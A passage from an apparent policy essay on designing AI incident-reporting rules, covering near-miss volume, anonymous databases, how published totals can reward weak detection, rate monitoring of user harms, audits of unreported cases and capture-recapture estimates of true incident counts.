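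Collecting every near miss would produce far more reports. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports of serious harm and 20,000 near misses, and its staff can read 2,000. If they chose at random, they would read only about 20 of the serious ones. They would have to prioritize some reports over others, which would make the regulator another gatekeeper. Expanding the list of reportable events is therefore worthwhile only if the regulator has enough staff to handle the additional reports.

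Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's system for aviation near misses. They doubt that voluntary reporting alone would get developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations. Kumar and colleagues point to NASA's warning that its voluntary reports can't show how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common. A similar AI database could still help engineers find hazards.

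Anonymity should make companies more willing to report, and Trout and colleagues call achieving it an "eminently solvable engineering problem". It may be harder than that, because there are so few frontier developers that the details of an unusual incident could reveal whose model was involved. Removing those details would make the report less useful. Secrecy also removes public pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. A reasonable compromise would be for regulators to keep the case files confidential but publish each company's totals and how widely its models were used.

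Published totals could discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose one company has 100 serious incidents and detects 90, while another has 300 and detects 30. If both report every incident they detect, both have obeyed the law, but the second appears safer because its published total is a third of the first's, even though it had more incidents. Larger fines for failing to report would make this worse, since they apply only to incidents a company knows about. A reporting duty therefore also needs a minimum standard for monitoring.

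For harms that build up gradually, Gomez and colleagues propose that companies monitor the rate and report abnormal increases, as banks do with fraud losses. OpenAI has already estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Anthropic looked at 1.5 million conversations for signs that its model could seriously undermine users' independence, and found them in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Rates like these don't depend on a journalist or a lawyer finding a victim. But each company chose its own definitions, and neither publishes the figures continuously. Regulators would need common definitions and a way to check the counting software.

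Auditors could apply reverse sampling to a company's decisions by grading a sample of dismissed alerts and unflagged activity against the legal threshold, without sending regulators thousands more reports. Companies would have to keep the records and give outsiders access to private conversations and security details. Illinois's law includes independent audits of compliance, according to Infobae. Those audits would reveal much more if they covered cases that companies decided not to report, as well as written reporting procedures.

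New York will also accept reports of suspected incidents from the public, so it will have a second list for capture-recapture. If companies reported 20 genuine incidents in a year, the public reported 30, and 6 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100. As with the hospital lists, the true number would probably be higher, since many incidents would be visible only to a company's own staff.
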